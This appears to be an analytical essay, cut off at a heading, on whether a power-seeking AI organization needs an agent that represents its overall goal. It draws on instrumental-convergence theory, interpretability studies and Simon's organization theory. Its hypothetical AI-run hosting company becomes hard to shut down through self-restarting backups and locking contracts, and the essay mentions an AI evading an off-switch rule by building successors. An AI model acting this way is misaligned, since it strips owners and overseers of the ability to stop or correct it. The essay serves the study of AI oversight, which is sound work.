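# Whether power-seeking by an organization needs a part that represents the whole goal

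## The question, and what power-seeking by an organization means

An AI organization is a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common objective. The agents are programs that act on their own over many steps, usually with a language model at the core. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model works out a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. When a job is too large for one agent, developers split it among several. An agent called the orchestrator receives the overall objective, divides it into subtasks, and assigns each to a unit, which may be a single agent or a group.

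The classic worry about capable agents is that they will seek power by gathering money, computing power and influence, and by making themselves hard to switch off, because these things help with almost any objective. This worry was originally about a single agent that holds a goal and reasons about how to reach it. In an organization, the orchestrator may do that reasoning, in which case one agent is seeking power. Or the same behavior may arise from divided tasks, feedback and units that are each good at a narrow job, without any agent that represents the overall objective.

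The answer affects how to keep an AI organization safe. If a power-seeking organization always contains a power-seeking part, inspectors can look for that part and retrain or remove it. If it doesn't always contain one, inspectors could examine every agent, find each one harmless, and still face an organization that nobody can stop.

### A hosting company run by AI agents

AI agents run every part of a hypothetical web-hosting company. Its owners give it one objective, which is to serve as many customers as possible without interruption. This is the whole goal, meaning the organization's objective as distinct from the narrower goals of its units. The orchestrator creates four units. A capacity unit must have enough servers ready for whatever demand arrives. A reliability unit must keep the service running through faults. A sales unit must sign up customers, and a legal unit must protect the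 company from disputes and broken agreements.

Each unit does its job well. Servers take months to arrive and demand fluctuates, so the capacity unit buys ahead and holds far more computing power than customers use. The reliability unit copies customers' data and the company's own control software to sites in several countries, and sets the copies to start up when a site goes offline. The sales unit signs hospitals and city governments to multi-year contracts. The legal unit ties electricity and chip suppliers to ten-year contracts with heavy penalties for withdrawal.

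After a few years the company has spare compute, a locked-in supply chain and backups that restart it after almost any failure. If the owners then want to close it, they have to break the supply contracts, leave hospitals without their records systems and shut down sites in several countries at the same time. Nobody told the company to become hard to stop, and a careful human manager might have taken every step that made it so.

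The company has made a power gain, meaning an increase in resources or control, whatever caused it. It is harder to say whether the company has engaged in power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping resources, influence or freedom from interference *because* they are useful for a goal. The story so far doesn't show whether anything in the company had that reason.

### Why almost any goal makes power useful

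Omohundro gave the idea its first influential form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restated the argument about resources: most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow a better outcome. A rational system that tries to get the best expected outcome will therefore develop subgoals about resources. A subgoal is a state that an agent pursues because it helps to reach a further goal.

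Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain "instrumental values" because attaining them would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. The candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with small ambitions can use surplus resources for backup systems and defenses. Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about to do so.

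Two features of Bostrom's account bear on organizations. First, the agent has to recognize that power would help, which Bostrom expects to become more likely as intelligence rises. The thesis therefore assumes means-end reasoning, in which an agent chooses an action because it expects the action to bring about a goal. Second, Bostrom notes that self-preservation may look odd in software that can copy itself and swap memories. A population of such agents might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons, and an observer might do better to identify its processes by the final values they serve than by bodies or memories. The hosting company is already somewhat like this, since it can replace every agent in its reliability unit overnight without losing anything that matters to its objective.

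Calling instrumental power-seeking a "drive" can mislead, because an agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. It needs only a goal and the ability to see what leads to it. Bostrom points out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file tax returns, though filing them serves most people's goals. *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, makes the same point with airplane passengers. They all have tickets, but it would be silly to conclude that they have a separate appetite for buying tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere.

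### Measuring power

The talk of "almost any goal" invites a mathematical treatment, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied one. They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step among a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, plays the part of a goal. For each reward function one can work out the optimal value of a state, the largest total reward an agent starting there could collect. Power is roughly the average of that optimal value over many reward functions:

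POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

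For example, suppose that an agent can move from one state to any of three outcomes and stay there forever, but can reach only one such outcome from another state. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With one outcome available, the agent gets an average reward of 1/2. With three, it chooses the best, whose reward averages 3/4 because the chance that all three rewards fall below x is x³. Since the outcomes last forever, these averages equal the POWER of the two states for any value of γ. With n outcomes, POWER is n/(n + 1), so each additional outcome adds less. Going from one outcome to two adds 1/6, while going from three to four adds only 1/20.

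For the hosting company, the three outcomes might be expanding, surviving a supplier's collapse, and moving into a new line of business, all of which spare compute makes possible. The single outcome might be closure. If an agent must choose between the two positions and cares only about where it ends up, closure is the best of the four outcomes under a quarter of reward functions, and staying open is better under the rest.

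Turner and colleagues' theorems do not depend on uniform draws. They cover any reward function, together with every version of it made by reshuffling which state gets which reward. If one state offers a copy of another state's options and perhaps some extra ones, at least as many of these versions give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A similar result covers which action is optimal. Shutdown is usually a terminal state, one that leads nowhere else, so for most reward functions an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man this means avoiding the ghosts, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's score. There are exceptions, including an environment in the paper where the route through high-power states is a detour for most goals. The theorems also concern ideal agents in small, fully visible worlds,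 though Turner's (2022) dissertation extends them to a wide range of other decision procedures.

Turner and colleagues count an action as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition doesn't refer to the agent's reasons, so a company that stumbled into a warehouse of free servers would satisfy it. The formula measures only the gain in power, so deciding whether an organization sought power or merely gained it also requires knowing why it acted.

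### Where rankings of power run out

Even as a measure of gain, a single number can be misleading, because some positions can't be ranked against each other. Tarsney works with lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and treats a position as powerful when an agent in it can bring about a wide range of them. In the clearest case, one position offers every lottery that another does and some more. An agent whose goals are unknown is then more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as it might when the agent gains an all-purpose resource like money, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Real positions seldom offer everything their alternatives do, since money spent on servers cannot be spent on lawyers. Tarsney also offers looser comparisons based on how wide a range of lotteries is, regardless of which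 particular outcomes it contains, but these too leave many pairs of positions unranked.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking is possible if the ranking is supposed to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof compares two options, restated here with four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that finds every outcome perfectly good except one disaster prefers the first option, because ruling out the disaster guarantees a good outcome, while the second option gives it a good outcome with probability 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which option confers more power without knowing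 something about the agent's goals.

The hosting company has units of both kinds. Its reliability unit is satisfied with any year without an outage, while its sales unit may care only about record growth. If they had to choose between another layer of backups and a large bet on new data centers, the two units would rank the options in opposite orders, and each could fairly say that its favorite puts the company in a stronger position. To settle the matter, somebody or something has to apply the whole goal, which is to have as many customers as possible and no interruption.

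Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a realistic chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any goal. The general thesis predicts much less when an agent shares the world with many others, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. A hosting company with rivals, regulators and creditors is in this second situation, at least at first.

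### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom combines in his statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals at once, and what serves one may conflict with another. A third, much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad's main conclusion is that the leading arguments fail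 to establish this third claim.

Two of Thorstad's objections concern the counting in Turner and colleagues' theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent only does things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most agents would enter it. Either they would, and the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike. If the agent would see this, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. Thorstad also calls the reshufflings of an agent's values that the theorems count "motivationally inert". Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would have that person robbing old ladies, but this has no bearing on what the person will do, since people act on the values they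 have.

These are good objections to predicting the conduct of an AI whose goals are unknown. They matter less for the hosting company, because its objective is known and spare compute and backups plainly help achieve it. But that doesn't establish that the company will pursue them, and this inference is harder to make for an organization than for an individual. In Thorstad's example, the person who would benefit from the money is also the one who would have to rob the bank. In the company, extra compute serves the whole goal, which the orchestrator holds, but the capacity unit buys it and may know only that it must keep servers ready. So Goal Realization can be true of an organization as a whole, while whether it will pursue what helps has to be examined separately for each part.

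### Three tests

The same purchase can be a windfall, a habit or a calculated step. An outside observer can tell these apart mainly by using three tests.

An organization passes the *gain test* if it gains power at all. Compute, cash, contracts and legal rights count, and so does a drop in other people's ability to stop it. A gain for the company need not be a loss for anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they proposed, so each has absolute power over the order. Idle servers in a warehouse are a little like that. Backups that restart themselves when the owners try to shut the system down are not, so an auditor should record the two kinds of gain separately. Passing the test shows only that the company gained power. It would pass if a rival went bankrupt and the rival's customers switched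 to it.

In the *rerouting test*, someone blocks one route to power, and an observer watches whether the organization finds another. Suppose a regulator forbids the company to buy more servers. If the company was buying them out of habit, it will stop growing, but if it was seeking capacity, it may lease machines, acquire a smaller host or pay customers to move their workloads to quieter hours. The LessWrong article calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy" and describes how an AI that is required to have an off-switch may build successors without one. The test is weak if the organization already has a planned response to the obstacle. For example, a capacity unit with a stored list of fallback suppliers will get around a ban on the first supplier by using the next one. A fair trial blocks the listed alternatives too, or creates an obstacle that nobody planned for.

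The *stopping test* is whether the organization gives up power once that power no longer serves its goal. The LessWrong article observes that a chess program usually protects its pawns but will sacrifice one if that leads to checkmate, because it doesn't protect pawns for their own sake. For the hosting company, the test is a lasting fall in demand that leaves it with idle servers so expensive to keep that prices rise and customers leave. If compute was a means to serving customers, the company will sell servers. If the capacity unit keeps buying because its instructions require a fixed reserve, compute is no longer a means to the whole goal. The test is informative only if the servers are expensive to keep because, as Bostrom's paperclip counter shows, an agent that has finished its task may keep resources that cost nothing for one more check.

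An organization can reroute cleverly yet fail to stop, which suggests that something in it is pursuing power competently but for a narrower goal than the one the owners gave. An organization that passes all three tests behaves as it would if it sought power for the sake of the whole goal. But the tests cover only behavior, so an observer who has run all three still does not know where in the organization the reasoning took place, or whether "reasoning" is the right word for it.

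### The argument that some part must be power-seeking

There is a natural line of thought on which the location hardly needs investigating, because some part of the organization must hold the goal and do the choosing:

1. Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping power because it serves a goal.
2. Something must connect the means to the goal.
3. Whatever connects them represents the whole goal.
4. A part that represents the whole goal and chooses power as a means is itself power-seeking.

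So some part of a power-seeking organization is power-seeking.

The word "because" in premise 1 can be read strictly, to mean that an agent takes power because it expects the power to help, or more loosely, to mean that a pattern of behavior persists because it has helped in the past. The LessWrong article allows for the looser case, in which programmers give a system more computing power, the system does better, and training then reinforces whatever policies go with having more of it. The result may look the same as planning. If the definition of power-seeking required the strict reading, no organization without a planner would count as power-seeking, however it behaved, and the argument would be easy to win but rather empty. The three tests help here because they describe what has to be explained without referring to anything inside the organization.

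Turner (2026), *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, makes a good case for premise 2. It argues that the world determines which plans are possible and what each one requires, but that something still has to pick one. This is a reply to writers on AI risk who locate the danger in the set of possible plans itself, since most plans that achieve something very ambitious would do great harm along the way. If a hallway has apples behind one one-way door and bananas behind another, the building prevents visitors from getting both but doesn't affect which fruit they prefer. A commenter objected that we can sometimes explain an outcome well enough by showing that nearly all the possibilities lead to it. When someone closes a sliding door between two gas containers, nearly every arrangement of the particles leaves them about evenly split, so we can explain the split without asking how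 the person moved the door. Perhaps most ways of running a successful hosting company likewise involve spare capacity, so that a company which succeeds will have it, however it makes decisions. That would explain a gain in power, but it explains much less convincingly why the company turns to leasing when the regulator bans purchases, or sells its servers when they become a burden. For those changes, something has to keep the company's actions in line with its goal as circumstances shift.

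The argument depends mostly on premise 3. To represent a goal is, roughly, to have an internal state that stands for it and guides behavior toward it. Premise 2 requires less than this, because Turner's "psychology" covers anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including simple heuristics. A capacity unit that uses a demand forecast and a price list therefore has a psychology, even if it has no notion of the company's overall objective. Its purchases might be connected to the whole goal through the instructions the orchestrator once wrote, the training that shaped the unit, or the way the four units react to one another. Someone can therefore accept premise 2 and still reject premise 3.

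Taken alone, premise 4 probably follows from the definition. But it describes a part that both represents the whole goal and chooses power as a means, and premise 3 supplies only a part that represents the goal. The hosting company's orchestrator considered the whole goal when it wrote four sets of instructions, but it may never have considered whether the company should be hard to stop. The reliability unit chose backups that restart themselves, but it considered only uptime. If one agent represents the goal and another chooses the means, neither fits the description in premise 4. The argument also assumes that a part of the organization connects the means to the goal. That connection could instead be made by the organization as a whole, or by people outside it who designed its routines and have since moved on to other work.

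## What it takes for a part to represent the whole goal

The third premise of that argument is that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal. Its plausibility depends on how much "represents" requires, and the word has at least four meanings. A system *records* a goal if some part of it contains a description of the goal, such as a sentence in a file. A part *tracks* the goal if it has a state that varies with progress toward the goal. A part *steers by* the goal if it uses that state to choose its actions, so that a different state would lead to different actions. A part *plans for* the goal if it compares courses of action by how well each would serve the goal.

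In the hosting company, a file with the owners' instructions records the whole goal. A program tracks the goal if it counts customers and minutes of downtime. An agent steers by the goal if it reads those counts every morning, cuts prices when customers leave and pauses new sign-ups when outages rise. The orchestrator plans for the goal if, before spending money on servers or lawyers, it works out how each expense would affect customers and downtime. These conditions get more demanding in this order, but meeting a later one doesn't always require meeting the earlier ones. For example, a program can track a goal that nobody has written down.

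Premise 3 needs representation in the sense of steering. If a record or a counter were enough, premise 3 would be true of almost any company with a filing system, but it wouldn't support premise 4, because a file doesn't choose anything. If planning were required, premise 4 would follow almost automatically, since a part that compares plans by the whole goal will choose power whenever power comes out best. But premise 3 would then say that only a planner can keep an organization's actions in line with its goal, which is a strong assumption. Steering also fits the rough definition of goal representation given earlier. However, premise 4 needs more than steering, because an agent that cuts prices whenever customers leave is steering by the whole goal without choosing power as a means to anything.

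It also matters which goal a part represents. The capacity unit may plan carefully to have enough servers, yet have no state that represents keeping customers online. An inspector who finds that a unit plans still has to find out what it is planning for.

### Internal objectives and useful predictions

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a standard close to planning. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate a system's purpose, which is what someone optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes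 for. Each unit of the hosting company has the purpose of serving the whole goal, whatever its own goal may be. On this account, no one can tell whether a system is an optimizer just by watching it from outside, because that depends on the algorithm it runs.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view, that we may credit a system with a goal whenever doing so reliably predicts its behavior. He called this approach the intentional stance. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. An opponent could use that description to predict that it would get to chase the queen around the board. Yet no line of the rival program mentioned bringing the queen out early, and the habit came from rules about other things. By Dennett's standard, the hosting company could want to be hard to stop even if none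 of its parts met any of the four conditions for that goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and ask how well it predicts what a system does. A clumsy system can have a goal too, so they build a reference policy for every level of success the system could reach. Each reference policy is as random as it can be while still reaching that level, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The score is

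MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | i) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π* ranges over the reference policies, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, i is the information available and n is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behavior. The score, called "maximum entropy goal-directedness", measures how much better the best reference policy predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

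Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, where cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best reference policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. For a coin flip, the average is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how strongly behavior depends on an outcome, regardless of direction.

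The measure does not reliably distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions carry no further information about a final outcome once an intermediate outcome is known, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So if the capacity unit's purchases affect customers only through the number of servers ready, the unit will score at least as high for servers as for customers, whatever its reasons. An experiment in a small grid world gave a similar result. When the researchers widened the region that an agent had to reach, agents that moved optimally scored lower on the true goal, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But a search for the best-fitting goal still gave high scores, because the agents always headed for the nearest squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares fit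 their behavior well. In a company, the goal of keeping a full reserve of servers may likewise predict a unit's conduct better than the goal that the reserve is meant to serve.

### Asking what would change the behavior

Experiments can separate means from ends where observation cannot. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it decides if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would still be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

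To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal model with a mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the rule by which the system decides, written here as M_D. This rule responds to the mechanism of another variable W if, for some pair of settings w and w′,

P(M_D | do(M_W = w), rest fixed) ≠ P(M_D | do(M_W = w′), rest fixed)

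where "do" means that an experimenter imposes the setting and the system has a chance to learn about it. W is something the system values for its own sake if two further things hold. The rule must still respond to M_W after the experimenter cuts W off from everything W affects, and it must stop responding once the experimenter cuts D off from everything D affects.

In one example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time and the mouse learns this, it should switch to going left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.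 But if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it values position only as a means of getting cheese.

The same experiment would work on the capacity unit. The experimenter would let the unit learn that extra servers no longer win or protect any customers, and then change how fast suppliers deliver. If the unit still adjusts its orders to the new delivery times, it values servers for their own sake. But the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the model leaves out customers, servers will look like the final goal of any unit that buys them.

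Observers can apply both formal accounts to the whole company by treating its units as a single decision-maker. The company might then score highly for the whole goal, or adapt whenever the route to that goal changes, even if no one has examined the internals of any agent. Such a result would justify saying that the company has the goal, but it would not support premise 3, which is about what is inside the company.

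### Goals and plans inside trained networks

Researchers who look for a goal inside a neural network usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact off the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows at most that the network tracks the fact. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting this way takes no planning. To show that the internal activity steers the network's behavior, researchers have to alter that activity and see the behavior change.

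The best evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through trial and reward, with no built-in model of how the game works. For every square on the board, they probed the network for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers gave the agent time to compute by making it stand still. They then built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity to favor the long one. In the final layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own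 path and 80.6% for the path of a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of similar size.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered a network of the same type. They found its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. Wiping the memory of those channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Where a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps. When two stretches of route conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

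These networks choose actions using an internal plan, which they build partly from the goal, since routes start at the targets. They probably also plan in the sense of the fourth condition, although the competition is between stretches of route, and it is debatable whether that counts as scoring whole plans against an objective. The networks learned all of this through training on reward, without anyone programming it in.

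The findings for language models are more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that comes later. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features that represented "accountant" were already active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Smaller versions often got "an" wrong. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it, although earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Planning for the article became more reliable with size, so these results are weak evidence about the limits of much larger models.

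Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a 20-billion-parameter model to walk across a grid to a goal square. Their probes located the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, an average of 57.9% were right on the imprecise map that the probes recovered from the model, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from misrepresenting the grid and not from failing to pursue the goal. It was harder to show that the model's representations controlled its moves. The researchers could change the moves only by altering the model's activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The model also picked up a key in 17% of runs on grids with no door to unlock. An agent can evidently acquire something that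 is usually useful when its goal gives it no reason to, so acquiring resources is weak evidence that an agent represents a goal.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence of steering. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model tasks with two to four listed steps. They found that the output of 122 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, contains a state that encodes the next step. They could usually read this state several tokens before the code for the step began. When they copied it into a program in another programming language, the model carried out the same step in that language in up to 96% of trials.

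The model does not seem to carry this state along as it writes. A network of this type uses up a layer each time it passes a result to a later word, so it would run out of layers within a few dozen words. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the code so far, and works out what is left to do. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. Transplanting the state that encodes progress had the predicted effect 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

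The researchers note that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single state that lasts throughout the action. Premise 3 doesn't require a lasting state, because a state that the model rebuilds before every choice can still guide every choice. A more serious limitation is that the tasks spelled out their steps, and a model can follow a list of steps without representing their purpose. A unit that receives its instructions from an orchestrator is in the same position.

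### Five hard cases

A mission statement that nobody reads records a company's whole goal, but rewriting it would not change what the company does. The statement may still predict the company's behavior very well, perhaps because the founders designed the company's routines with the same aim in mind. Dennett's approach would then attribute the goal to the company, even though the statement does not cause the behavior.

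A revenue dashboard doesn't quite track the whole goal, since revenue can rise while customers leave over higher prices. If the owners replace it with a display of customers and downtime, whether anything steers by the display depends on who reads it and what they do next. An engineer could test this by feeding the display false numbers for a week, much as Bush and colleagues altered a network's activity to see whether the agent changed its behavior. If the sales unit responds by offering discounts, the unit and the display together are steering by the whole goal. They may still not be planning, because the unit could be following a fixed rule for granting discounts, which requires no foresight.

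The objective in an orchestrator's prompt looks like the easiest case for premise 3. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model kept going back to such text, which suggests that the text can be a working part of the model's decisions. But the same language model might run every agent in the company, and only the orchestrator's copy has the owners' objective in its prompt. The model and that prompt therefore represent the whole goal together, and an inspector who examined only the model's weights would miss it. If the orchestrator writes four sets of instructions in the first week and never runs again, its prompt becomes another unread mission statement, even though the units still follow instructions that came from it. An engineer can test whether the objective is still in use by changing it and watching whether the division of work changes, and then whether the units do anything differently.

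A reward function used only in training need not be present in the finished system. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to either, because both goals earned the same reward in training. We can't tell from the reward function which goal the agent has learned, or whether it has learned a goal or only a set of habits. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy that can no longer learn is generally not an agent by their test, while the policy together with its training process is. A unit in an AI organization may therefore serve the whole goal because developers trained it on the company's results, yet meet none of the four conditions for that goal. Or it may have learned to plan for what the reward measured, as the Sokoban networks did. Distinguishing these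 cases requires examining the unit's internal workings or testing it in unfamiliar conditions.

The last case is the hardest for premise 3. Suppose the owners replace the orchestrator with two agents. One has only the goal of getting as many customers as possible, and the other has only the goal of keeping service from ever stopping. The first proposes expansions, and the second rejects any that would push expected downtime above a fixed limit. Together they may build up spare capacity, find new suppliers when a regulator blocks the old ones, and sell servers that have become a burden, and so pass the gain, rerouting and stopping tests. Yet each agent plans for only half of the company's goal, and neither has a record of the whole. A defender of premise 3 could reply that the limit on downtime settles how the two halves trade off, and so represents the whole goal. But the limit is one number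 in a procedure and doesn't represent either half.

Actor-critic systems, a standard design in machine learning, have a similar division. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the best estimate. In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, the critic aims only at accurate estimates and the actor only at following them, so neither aims at reward. A model of the same system with fewer variables shows one agent that tries to influence the reward. They also discuss a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, from which an analyst would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the reward.

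If "part" could mean any group of agents, premise 3 would hold, but it would no longer help inspectors find anything smaller than the organization to retrain or remove. The pair would count as the part that represents the whole goal, whether or not a pair can hold an attitude that neither member holds, and the entire organization would count as a part too.

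## How dividing a goal into parts produces subgoals

The owners of the hosting company want as many customers as possible and no interruptions, but a purchasing agent can't tell from that goal how many servers to order. Someone has to work out what the goal requires, then what those requirements require, until the answers are specific enough to act on. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, spent much of his career describing how organizations do this. His account helps show which agents need to know the whole goal.

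### Ends that are also means

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) describes a person walking to a mailbox. The walker tightens some leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach the mailbox, goes there to mail a letter, and mails the letter to give somebody information. Each action serves a goal, which usually serves a more distant goal. In *Herbert A. Simon*, Simonsen (1994) quotes the general rule that each level is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above it. Ready servers are therefore an end for the agent that negotiates with chip suppliers and a means for the orchestrator.

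In an organization, people at different levels make different decisions. Simon points out that an army major doesn't fire the machine gun but probably affects the battle more than any one gunner does, by deciding where the gunner will stand and what to aim at. Simon analyzes such decisions by their value premises, which concern what goals to pursue, and their factual premises, which concern how the world works. In an example that Simonsen quotes, a park foreman chooses among jobs like cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The foreman's value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use, and the factual premises are budgets, work methods and costs.

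The capacity unit's value premise is that it should have enough servers ready, and its factual premises include forecasts of demand and delivery times. The orchestrator gave the unit this value premise because of its own factual judgment that customers leave when servers run out. A factual conclusion at one level thus becomes a value at the next level down. Authority, as Simon defines it, keeps the unit from reopening the question, because a subordinate lets a superior's decision guide the work "without deliberation on his own part on the expedience of those premises".

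Simon saw three weaknesses in this scheme. First, a chain of means and ends hides the comparison between alternatives. More servers would help customers, but spending the same money on faster software might help them more. Second, the scheme doesn't separate facts from values cleanly. Police departments try to catch criminals partly to punish them and partly to protect the public, so catching criminals is both an end and a means. Third, the scheme doesn't account enough for time. A ten-year supply contract helps customers this year but may shut out a cheaper supplier later.

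To answer these objections, Simon described an ideal decision differently. The decision-maker lists every available strategy, works out all the consequences of each one, and compares those consequences.

### Why organizations divide goals at all

Nobody can carry out that procedure, because people know only some of the consequences of their choices, can't fully anticipate how much they will value the results, and think of only a few of the alternatives. Simon called this bounded rationality. In a passage that Simonsen quotes, he remarked that if people had no such limits, administrative theory would consist of a single rule, to choose whatever best achieves your goals.

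In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea of subgoals to a study of playgrounds in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department managed the playgrounds together. Their leaders seemed to agree on the objectives but kept arguing over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't, because neither could measure what an extra dollar achieved. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Simon concluded that when people can't connect an organization's goals to concrete actions, they judge their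 decisions by subgoals that they can connect to actions.

The lecture lists several ways to make such problems manageable. Decision-makers can settle for an option that is good enough. They can replace an abstract goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can observe. They can also divide the decisions among specialists and coordinate them through communication and authority. March and Simon had combined subgoals and specialists in their book *Organizations* (1958) and called this factoring. To factor a problem, someone asks what means would achieve the general goal, treats each means as a subgoal, and assigns it to a separate unit. The unit can then do the same with its subgoal. The parts should be nearly independent, so that each unit can work with a simplified picture of the situation.

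An AI orchestrator has different limits from a human manager, but this reasoning applies as long as the job is too large for it. An orchestrator that could work out every purchase and repair itself might still use other agents for speed, but it could send them exact orders and leave them nothing to reason about. The more an orchestrator leaves its units to work out, the more means-end reasoning happens outside the agent that has the owners' objective.

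### When the parts are nearly independent

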